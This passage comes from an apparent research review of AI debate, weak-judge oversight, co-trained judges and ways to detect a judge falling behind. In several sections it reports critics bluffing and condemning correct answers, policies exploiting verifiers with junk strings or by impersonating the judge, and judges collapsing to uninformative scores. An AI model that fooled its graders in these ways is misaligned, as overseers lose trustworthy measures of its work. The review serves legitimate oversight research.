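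Even with the normal judge, critiques in early runs without a length limit grew until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer arguments. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a hacked judge by default unless developers restrict the players. But word limits can also keep a critic from explaining a flaw, because it can point out a division by zero in fifty words but may need several hundred to explain why an argument about mathematical limits fails.

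### What a critic knows and what it can get across

The researchers then asked whether the critic was failing to find errors or failing to explain them. They froze the policy that wrote the solutions and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers. One version rewarded the critic for correctly deciding whether a solution was right. The other rewarded it when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict after reading the critic's argument.

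The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Similarly, Saunders and colleagues found that their model could detect flaws in summaries that its critiques failed to explain. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy for the critic to learn from, or that the judge may rarely abandon its first impression.

Part of the difficulty comes from the task, because the judge has to decide only whether the final answer is right. A critic can find a real mistake in the working without showing that the answer is wrong. Debate should work better when the judge grades whole proofs.

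### When a critique improves a weak judge's verdict

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how a critique affects a judge when no model is being trained against the judge. A strong model wrote a solution, a copy of that model criticised it, and a weaker judge gave a verdict. The critic could agree with the solution if it found nothing wrong. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require working out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The researchers later added competition maths in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

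The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for spotting right answers with one for spotting wrong answers. If 60% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything gets 75 for the right ones and 0 for the wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 37.5. Each row of the table lists the model that wrote and criticised the solutions, followed by the judge.

| Task | Writer and critic; judge | Answer alone | Answer with the writer's defence | Answer with one critique | Full debate |
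|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro; Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6; Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5 122B; Qwen3.5 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Programs | gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Programs | Qwen3.5 35B; Qwen3 4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 122B; Qwen3.5 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
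| Maths | gpt-oss-120B; gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5 35B; Qwen3 4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Elasky and colleagues report that debate helped in five of these eight cases, but they compare it with showing the judge the writer's unopposed defence. That defence often makes the judge worse, and developers don't have to show it to the judge. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, adding one critique clearly helped in four cases, by 7 to 19 points. In the other four, it moved the score by less than three points in either direction. On maths, the gpt-oss judge did best when it saw no arguments.

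Further rounds of argument barely improved the verdicts where a critique helped. A developer who only wants a label for each answer could therefore stop after one critique and use much less compute. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to training, where a rebuttal might affect what the models learn.

The critiques mostly helped judges reject wrong answers, which is the kind of improvement that matters most for training. In the three successful pairings on puzzles and programs, the false positive rate was 7.3 to 10 points lower with debate than with the writer's defence, while the share of right answers rejected hardly changed.

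### Two conditions for a useful critic

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critique helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairings that failed on programs, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was less than a point better than its judge.

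To test the second condition, the researchers looked in the transcripts for signs that a judge had done its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time after reading the writer's defence, but only 31% of the time after a full debate. The smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. In the three pairings where debate helped, the rate in full debates was between 91% and 100%. The failing judges tended to summarise what the critic had said instead of testing it.

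Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't fully separate them from the effect of general ability, since the successful pairings included the strongest models. A developer with a few hundred labelled answers can still use the conditions as a check before deployment, by measuring whether the critic beats the judge and reading transcripts to see whether the judge verifies anything.

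Even the successful judges may have checked less than their transcripts suggest. Their scores with a critic came within three points of the critic's own. In the researchers' later figures, the judge Qwen3.5 35B had a recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) of 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Critics are presumably wrong more often on harder questions, which would lower the second figure even if the judge were checking their claims. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judge is largely accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

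A judge that only repeats the critic's opinion is no safeguard. The developer could ask the critic directly, but usually doesn't because they don't trust the stronger model to grade its own work. A critic copied from the policy also tends to overlook the policy's own mistakes, as Lu and colleagues found when models judged their own answers. A more capable policy brings a more capable critic, but that critic can only help with errors that the policy can recognise in its own work.

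Michael objected in a comment that a critic free to agree isn't really an opponent, and that the set-up tests a grader with extra scaffolding. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debates were not adversarial. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, but results were similar on balanced accuracy, where debate beat the writer's defence by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings on puzzles and programs. Neither point addresses how the critic would behave if its reward depended on winning.

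### When the critic learns to fool the judge

A critic whose reward depends on winning can fool the judge into rejecting right answers, just as a policy can fool it into accepting wrong ones. Wells, Velja and colleagues saw a critic do this when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both policy and critic, with a frozen Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, on the harder problems from MATH, a public set of competition questions (*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, 2026).

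The critic learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in strong, emotive terms. In the longer version of the debate, it also learned to agree with the solution at first, then denounce it in its final turn, when the policy could no longer reply. After the first 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy fell sharply, mainly because it rejected more and more correct answers. Replacing the judge with a copy of the policy's starting model, which had been nearly perfect before training, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

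The policy still improved. With the Llama judge, it became more accurate than a policy that had argued unopposed, though less accurate than one trained on the true answers. A policy can still learn from a harsh judge because training compares answers to the same question. Suppose the judge accepts only 10% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Its accuracy is very low if most answers are right, but a right answer still gets ten times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Learning is slower, though, because the judge often rejects every answer in a group. If a group contains four right and four wrong answers, the chance that the judge accepts any of them is 1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.99⁴, or about 37%. In the remaining groups, every answer gets zero reward, so the policy learns nothing.

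Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they instructed the critic to mislead their weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing them, but the policy's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. How much this matters to a developer depends on how the model is used. Wells and colleagues note that a deployed policy would normally answer without debate, so only the quality of its answers may matter. But the same model plays both roles, and training it to write persuasive false accusations conflicts with the aim of making it honest.

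These results come from one run of each version, with each turn capped at 768 tokens. Wells and colleagues spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than for the unopposed policy, so they don't claim debate is the better method.

### Does the critic need training?

If training a critic teaches it to mislead the judge, a developer might do better not to train it. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) tested this without training any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 texts per question. For each exchange, a weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6 35B, estimated the probability that the solution was right. The researchers could then simulate a better-trained policy by picking the best-scoring of ten or twenty solutions, and a better-trained critic by picking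 the critique that lowered the solution's score most.

On programming problems, picking solutions with the judge alone raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct solutions. With an ordinary critique added, stronger selection improved accuracy instead. The same happened with proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. Rebuttals helped on programs and grid puzzles but made the choice of Lean proofs worse.

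Picking the strongest critiques added almost nothing beyond the effect of having any critique. The researchers can't rule out a small benefit, because the test covers only 28 questions and the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger. In a follow-up, one of them found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while choosing the most damaging critique added little except on programs with rebuttals.

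In one of their examples, the winning critique was itself wrong. A contest problem asks how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a tree, and Sonnet had guessed a formula from the sample case. For a tree with a centre and two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The true average is 5, which is one step out from the centre, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. One critique worked through this case, also arrived at 6, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The winning critique claimed that the true average was 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The judge was right to reject the solution, because the formula is wrong, but it could have found the critique's error too by calculating the average itself. It answers with a single word, so it had little room to check anything.

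Other experiments favour training the critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the policy. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic together so that the generator would write factually accurate text and correct code. They also found that a critic that keeps learning beats a fixed one. Their method reduces the need for outside verification but still relies on it, so the critic gains less from bluffing than it would if it only had to persuade a weak judge.

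### Why the results differ

Arcadia Alignment's method applies much less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning. A policy that picks the best of twenty solutions can use only tricks that already appear in those twenty, and an ordinary critic catches most of them. Over thousands of training steps, a policy can learn a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic can't adapt to it. Kenton and colleagues found signs that such tricks carry over easily to new problems. When they trained a policy on a fifth of the problems, the rewards it earned from the judge carried over better than the rewards it earned for correct answers. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary little between questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

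The disagreement between Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues is harder to explain. Wells and colleagues blame their debate rules, which gave the critic the last word and no reason to be honest. But those rules can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment also had the last word and earned its reward only from rejections, and the judge's MCC still held up.

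Kenton and colleagues point instead to how little room the policy had to improve. The Qwen policy could already solve most of its MATH problems, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it with a short limit on reasoning. A critic that faces mostly correct answers has few real errors to report, so it can earn much reward only by bluffing. This explanation fits the behaviour Wells and colleagues saw, though neither team tested it directly.

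The judge and the word limits probably matter at least as much. Kenton and colleagues' judge, Flash Lite, reasoned at length and could solve two-thirds of the problems. When they stopped it from reasoning, their critic also turned to bluffing. In their early runs without word limits, the critic won almost every debate. The critic that Wells and colleagues trained also talked its judge into rejecting most solutions. A critic as capable as the policy can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness, but the judge still has to be strong enough to resist the critic.

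A direct test would vary the judge's strength, the word limit and the difficulty of the problems one at a time within a single training set-up. It would also need tasks without a final answer to check, where Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely plausible one.

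## Can a judge be trained to improve along with the policy?

Debate gives a judge better arguments to read but doesn't change the judge. Developers can also keep training the judge as the policy improves, but they need labels, which are verdicts on the policy's answers for the judge to learn from. Developers have taken labels from people, answer keys and the model itself, and whether the judge gets better depends largely on which source they use.

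### How a trained judge goes out of date

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how accurately judges grade answers from newer models. They trained three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to pick the right answer from a pair, using three training methods on each to produce nine judges. The training answers came from four weaker models that each solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style maths problems. The test answers came from five stronger models that each solved 42% to 50%. All nine judges were less accurate on the stronger models' answers than on the weaker models', by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

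Stronger models' mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, so Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the stronger models' answers. These judges beat the outdated ones on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points and nearly matched them on the weaker models' answers, so a developer loses little by refreshing a judge. Continuing to train an outdated judge on the new answers also helped, and for two of the three models it worked almost as well as training a new one.

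Refreshing a judge with new answers is not enough if the questions also change. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, perhaps because they had partly memorised the solutions. The study measured accuracy on fixed answers, so it can't show how accurate the refreshed judges would remain while a policy trained against them.

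### New labels from people

The oldest way to update a grader is to pay people for new labels. A reward model first learns from an untrained policy's answers, most of which are poor. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that this makes the reward model's scores unreliable for the better answers the policy writes later. Developers respond by having people label the improved policy's answers and retraining the reward model before they train the policy further. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that this can improve a model significantly.

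New labels are valuable because training exposes the judge's weaknesses. In the earlier example of a judge with a concentrated weakness, someone who labels 100 wrong answers before training will see about five of the kind the judge usually accepts. After two rounds of training, they will see about 81, so most of the labels will correct that weakness.

However, developers have to keep collecting labels. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a reward model updated alongside one policy may not work for a completely new one. It seems to learn more about that one policy's mistakes than about mistakes in general. *RLHF Deciphered* also describes the procedure as expensive and slow.

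Human labels come from outside the model, but the raters in Wen and colleagues' study often accepted a trained policy's wrong answers. If the same answers fool both the raters and the reward model, retraining on the raters' labels reinforces the mistake.

Experiments often replace the people who supply the labels with a model and treat its choices as correct, so they can't show what happens when a policy learns to fool those people. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), the policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and a simulator of human feedback chooses between two of the sixteen. The reward model learns from these choices before the policy's next update. The paper reports that earlier methods of continuous updating worked for a while and then failed badly, and that its own method does better. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a much larger reward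 model in place of the labellers.

### Labels from the model itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), one model writes answers, scores them by following a judging prompt, and trains on its own preferences. Repeating this made it better at both following instructions and judging, although the gains will probably level off, according to the paper. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also has the model judge the same answer twice and decide which judgment is better, which gives it training data for judging as well as answering. Neither method needs human labels beyond those used to train the starting model.

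If every label comes from the model itself, training can bring its answers and verdicts into closer agreement without making either more accurate. Suppose a policy answers 100 questions many times each, and its most common answer is right on 60 of them. A developer without an answer key treats the most common answer as correct, trains the judge to accept it, and trains the policy on the judge's verdicts. Eventually the policy always gives its most common answer and the judge always accepts it, including on the 40 questions where it is wrong, so the judge's false positive rate is 100%.

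Such training can still look like progress. Wang's policies became more consistent without solving more problems, and the judge in Zhou's self-play experiments accepted many more answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a very pure form of the procedure, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. That reward can help if the model's most likely answers are better than its typical ones, but it can't correct an answer that the model is confidently wrong about.

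*CoVerRL* (2026) tries to solve this problem, which it calls the consensus trap, without an answer key. One model writes solutions and checks them, and the most common answer to each question serves as a provisional label. The model discards common answers that fail its own check and trains on the rest in both roles. Better checking should give cleaner labels, which should improve the solutions and, in turn, the next set of labels. But the checker also learns from those labels, so it can remove a shared mistake only if it has learned more than that common answers are right.

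Training is circular unless at least some of the labels depend on whether the answer is right, and not just on the model's existing judgments.

### Labels from an answer key

An answer key provides such labels, but applying one correctly can be hard. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that compare a policy's final answer with the known one. Almost every answer the programs accepted was right, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average because of differences in form, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models. So a fixed program can also fall behind an improving policy, though by being too strict.

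Huang and colleagues therefore had a small model check the answers that the program rejected. A policy trained with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the checker averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for a policy trained with the program alone. They then trained the small model specifically to judge. Among answers that the program had rejected, this raised the share of right answers the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were right from 68% to 73%.

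The better judge produced a worse policy, whose accuracy peaked at 55.6%. After about 450 training steps, the policy's reward rose sharply while its accuracy fell. It had learned to answer with long strings of gibberish or with a single symbol such as "{", a junk answer that Lyu and colleagues later planted on purpose. The researchers measured accuracy with GPT-4o, which was given the correct answers and agreed closely with human graders.

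Huang and colleagues also tested judges directly on thirteen kinds of junk answers. Training had made their judge more vulnerable to most of the kinds they highlight. For example, it accepted 35.0% of answers that opened with a misleading phrase, such as a claim that the answer is correct, up from 21.7% before training. The untrained judge was vulnerable too, accepting empty symbols 23.6% of the time, but the policy never exploited this in training. They suspect a stronger policy would have.

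The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a trained judge that gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, did hold up. It was more accurate than the judge that failed and accepted at most 1.1% of the highlighted kinds of junk. When a policy trained against it, the rewards it gave stayed very close to GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues recommend this type of judge because they think there is less for junk to steer when the judge writes no reasoning.

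That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model that also scores an answer directly, with the known answer in view. On a standard test of such graders, it was more accurate than others up to six times its size. But when the researchers kept it frozen, the policy earned nearly the maximum reward while becoming far less accurate.

To remedy this, they update the reward model at every training step. A program finds one of the policy's answers that matches the key, and another model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewrite. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores because two of the published averages don't match them.

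| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Program with the answer key | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The updates prevented the collapse, but the reward model's accuracy on the standard test stayed at about 89.7% throughout. They presumably helped by correcting its scores for the kind of answer the policy was currently writing, which a fixed test set doesn't contain. However, the updated reward model beat the program that supplied its labels by only half a point.

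*RL Tango* (2025) trained a judge that began weaker than its policy at maths. The judge marks each step of a solution and then gives an overall verdict, and its reward depends mainly on whether that verdict matches the answer key. The judge takes one training step for every three the policy takes. On a test of finding errors in competition maths, the trained judge scored 43.9 out of 100. An ordinary chat model of the same family and size scored 32.6, and a maths model ten times the size scored 45.5. On the two hardest parts of the test, the trained judge beat the larger maths model.

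In a smaller experiment with a word puzzle, the researchers froze either the policy or the judge. With the policy frozen, the judge soon stopped improving because it saw no new kinds of mistake. With the judge frozen, the policy ended up worse than one trained on the answer key alone. So each depended on the other's progress, at least on this task.

Joint training can also break down in ways that ordinary training doesn't. Early in *RL Tango*'s training, most solutions were wrong, so the judge learned to reject everything until the researchers gave the rare correct solutions more weight. *V1* (2026) trained a programming model to both write and judge solutions, with tests as the ground truth. Its judge learned to score every program about 0.5, which is never badly wrong, until the researchers rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth. When the judge trained on pairs of wrong programs,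 the policy could start writing empty programs.

*RL Tango* argues, against Huang and colleagues' advice, that a judge that writes out its reasoning is harder to exploit because its verdicts vary from one attempt to the next. Its experiments hardly tested this, because the answer key always supplied part of the policy's reward and the judge's share shrank to almost nothing by the end of training. Only a developer with an answer key can limit the judge's influence in this way.

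### How DeepSeek trained a judge of proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) alternates between improving a judge and improving a policy for written proofs, which often have no final answer to check.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 contest problems, and mathematicians scored a random sample of them, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A judge then learned to list a proof's flaws and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians' score, so it earned 0.5 if it gave 0.5 to a perfect proof.

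This reward left a loophole, because the judge could correctly score a bad proof 0 while inventing the flaw. Shao and colleagues also had mathematicians grade the judge's written analyses, and used those grades to train a second judge, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws exist and justify the score. They multiplied the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, and the average grade for its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while its scores stayed as accurate. The meta-verifier gave those grades, so they are weaker evidence than new grades from mathematicians would be.

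The policy then trained with the judge's score as its reward. It also had to assess its own proof, because without training it tended to call its proofs correct even when the judge easily found flaws. Apart from a check on format, the reward was

0.76 × judge's score for the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment,

where the quality depends on how closely the policy's score matches the judge's and on how well it explains the flaws. If the judge gives a proof 0, the policy can earn up to 0.24 by admitting and explaining the flaw, but nothing by claiming that the proof is perfect.

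As the policy improves, its proofs contain subtler errors, so the judge needs new labels. At first, mathematicians supplied them, using several of the judge's analyses of each proof to look for flaws. In the last two rounds, an automatic process supplied all the labels. The judge analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks every analysis that reports a flaw. If enough confirmed analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label. If no reported flaw survives the check, the label is 1. The system drops unclear cases or sends them to experts.

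This process can produce better labels than the judge's usual verdicts. Suppose each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw. If the analyses are independent, at least one of sixteen will find it 97% of the time, but a majority will find it less than 1% of the time. The meta-verifier then has to recognise that the rare objection is right, which Shao and colleagues argue is easier than finding the flaw.

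However, if the judge never notices a certain kind of flaw, more analyses won't help. The process labels the flawed proof as perfect, and the next judge learns to accept it. The judge and the policy are versions of the same model, so they probably share some blind spots. Mathematicians could catch such flaws while they were labelling the proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels matched expert judgment well, but give no figures.

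In the final test, the system wrote 64 proofs for each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best for up to sixteen rounds. Mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, where it also earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems it usually identified real flaws in its own work.

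These results avoid the circularity problem because mathematicians graded the proofs. They show that the finished judge was good enough to guide the system to correct proofs, but not how its error rates changed from round to round. The Chinese and Putnam problems were also public well before the paper, so the model may have seen some solutions. Shao and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems is weaker evidence because their own judge did the grading, which would favor a policy that had learned to score well with that kind of judge.

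### Tasks without an answer key or expert labels

On tasks such as creative writing, where experts may disagree about what makes a good answer, labels can come from a larger model. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) improves a critic and a writer in turn over three rounds, with scores from gpt-oss-120B as the reward. This keeps the labels outside the pair, but the method still relies on a frozen judge. Liu and colleagues' policy learned to deceive gpt-oss-120B without ever training against it.

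*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead makes pairs of answers in which the better one can be predicted from how the system produced them. A challenger learns to write difficult tasks, a solver learns to answer them, and a judge scores the answers. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer ranks above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver is trained to answer well. In the other, the system splits a task into parts, answers each, and combines the results, and this answer ranks above one the solver wrote in a single attempt. The second kind gives the judge examples that are better than the solver's usual work, so that the judge can recognise the solver's next improvements.

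The judge's own scores don't determine either ranking, which avoids the most direct form of circularity. But the rankings are right only on average. A combined answer may be longer without being better, and the judge could then learn to prefer length, as Gao and colleagues' reward models did. The judge could also learn to recognise the challenger's style instead of poor answers.

Chu and colleagues report that their system, *J-Zero*, kept improving for at least ten rounds, whereas two other self-play methods got worse after two rounds. One of those was *G-Zero* (2026), which has no judge and learns from how hints change the solver's answers. *J-Zero* led by an average of 4.2 points on eleven benchmarks with answer keys and 8.0 points on three without. The smaller gain is better evidence because the answer keys weren't used in training and so provide an independent check. The system started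 with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as its judge, which brought in preferences from outside the loop.

Measurements of the physical world can provide a similar check. *VeriFine* (2026) alternates between improving a judge and improving a policy on embodied reasoning (reasoning about how to act in physical surroundings). Each round looks for errors in the judge's assessments that the improved policy exposes, corrects the judge, and trains the policy again. The policy's reasoning score rose from 67.70 to 70.59 and then 71.61. It also had the lowest average displacement error of the methods compared, although training never rewarded its actions. This error is the usual measure of how far a predicted path strays from the real one. The judge plays no part in measuring it, so the improvement can't come from the policy learning to produce whatever the judge rates highly.

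## How would anyone notice that a judge has fallen behind?

A developer who trains a policy with a judge mostly watches the share of answers the judge accepts, which rises whether the policy improves or learns to fool the judge. The developer could distinguish the two by comparing the judge's verdicts with correct ones, but a developer who has correct verdicts for the whole task can use them as the reward and doesn't need the judge. So a judge's failures are hardest to see on the tasks where developers depend on it most.

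A policy's score can also fall as the policy improves. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves this for a simple case in which the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One policy gets those 80 and five more right, and a later policy gets those 80 and 15 more right. The first policy shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, so it matches the judge on 95 questions. The later policy shares only five, so it matches on 85 and appears ten points worse. The researchers also used GPT-4's answers to a general-knowledge test, 84% of which were right, as the key. This reversed the order of Claude Sonnet and two invented versions of it that were 5 and 10 points more accurate.

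Evidence that a judge has fallen behind has to come from somewhere other than its scores. OpenAI planted bugs to test its critics, and several research teams used answer keys to track judges' false positive rates during training. But people can only plant bugs they have thought of, and some tasks have no answer key.

### Comparing two judges

A developer can use a second judge to check the first without knowing the correct verdicts. When two judges give opposite verdicts on the same answer, one of them is wrong, and the developer can send just those answers to experts. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) did this with Omni-MATH, which has 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems. The judges were GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, an inexpensive open model that the makers of Omni-MATH trained to compare final answers with reference answers.

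A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647, and set aside 247 that can't be graded against a reference answer, such as requests for a proof. Five models then answered the remaining 4,181. The last two columns show how many points higher or lower each model scored under Omni-Judge than under GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference, easiest quarter | Difference, hardest quarter |
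|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −6.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | +3.9 |

Omni-Judge ranks Kimi first, and GPT-5 mini ranks Gemini first. On the hardest quarter of the problems, the gap between those two models changes by about 16 points depending on the judge. Ballon and colleagues conclude that judges disagree more as problems get harder. The difference between the judges grows steadily for Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, but for GPT-5 and Kimi it changes direction, with one judge going from harsher than the other to more lenient.

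Total scores also hide much of the disagreement between judges. The two judges' totals for GPT-5 differ by only one point, but the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers, about 8%. These figures imply that Omni-Judge rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. These disagreements mostly cancel out in a total score, but not in training, where each verdict is a separate reward.

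Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. They found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those not caused by faults in the dataset. Usually it had misjudged whether two expressions were equal. For instance, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6.

That 96.4% applies only to the 8% of answers on which the judges disagreed, so Omni-Judge could still be right about 92% of the time overall. Nobody examined the answers on which the judges agreed, and GPT-5 mini may also have missed some of GPT-5's mistakes because it is closely related to the model it was grading.

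The main weakness of comparing judges is that it misses the mistakes they share. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of answers and their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of answers. If they share eight of every ten mistakes, they disagree on only 4%. A developer who saw disagreement fall from 18% to 4% would probably take it as good news, although neither judge had improved. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, so comparing judges may well catch a smaller share of errors as the judges get better.

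Both judges clearly failed on some of the problems that the mathematician set aside. Sixty-one of those problems came from contests that supplied a picture. GPT-5 replied to 28 of them that it didn't have enough information, and the researchers confirmed that it was right. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. If those verdicts were used as rewards, the policy would learn to guess what was in the picture. Both judges also rejected many good estimates. One problem asks for an estimate of how many whole numbers up to a million have a certain property. GPT-5 answered 143,498, and the true figure is 130,348. The contest's formula would give that answer about 18 points out of 25, but Omni-Judge gave it none. The two judges agreed on 88% of the estimation problems, so a developer who looked only at disagreements would miss most of these failures.

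The audit also traced 11 of the 100 disagreements to a wrong or incomplete reference answer and three to an ambiguous problem. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference lists four pairs, but GPT-5 described an infinite family that includes 2 and 9, a valid pair missing from the reference (2 × 9 − 1 = 17, and 4 + 81 = 85 = 5 × 17). GPT-5 mini, instructed to treat the reference as correct, rejected GPT-5's answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, though for bad reasons. An audit that trusted the reference would have counted this as Omni-Judge's mistake rather than GPT-5 mini's.

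Expert audits may not be fully independent of the models either. In at least one hard case, the mathematicians worked with five language models to decide whether two formulas were equal, including GPT-5, whose answer they were checking.

### Agreement with human raters

Developers more often validate a judge by measuring how closely it agrees with people. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) did this for 54 models. The judges scored 1,994 answers, mostly to questions about documents, by comparing each with a reference answer. Three trained annotators scored the same answers as wrong, partly right or right. The annotators agreed with one another at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.801.

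A judge counted as human-like if its agreement with the annotators was within one standard deviation of their agreement with one another. Twenty-three judges passed. Another four, labeled super-consistent, agreed with the annotators even more closely. Two of them, Mixtral 8x22B (0.813) and Llama 3 70B (0.811), date from 2024. The chat version of GPT-5 failed the test with a score of 0.720, about the same as GPT-4's 0.723.

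The newer model may really be worse at this task. But a judge can also lose agreement with human raters by being right when they are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the raters catch 12 of them. A judge that copies the raters agrees with them every time and accepts the other eight wrong answers. A perfect judge agrees with the raters on 92 answers, for a kappa of about 0.71, which is below the human-like range. When raters miss errors, a judge scores higher on this measure if it misses the same ones. A fall in agreement can therefore mean the judge has fallen behind the model it grades or moved ahead of the raters. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can't determine whether super-consistent judges are more reliable or are oversimplifying.

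In this study the raters had a reference answer and were probably right most of the time, so the effect may be small. It should be larger for the kind of policy Wen and colleagues studied, whose wrong answers people often accepted. The 1,994 answers also came from four older models, including Mixtral 8x22B, the top-ranked judge. A high score therefore doesn't show that a judge can grade a current policy. Agreement is more useful for ruling out judges such as Llama 3.2 1B, which scored 0.005, no better than chance.

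Human ratings are expensive, so developers sometimes collect only some and have a model supply the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, for example, experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The judge's 51.9% agreement on the full set therefore mostly measures how often it agrees with another model. The paper calls this a real weakness. When the judge disagrees with one of those 39 labels, either may be wrong.

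### Checking and correcting a judge with a few true labels

The most direct check is to have experts grade a random sample of the current policy's answers and compare their verdicts with the judge's. This measures the judge's error rates on those answers, but it takes more labels than one might expect, because only the wrong answers in the sample can be used to estimate the false positive rate.

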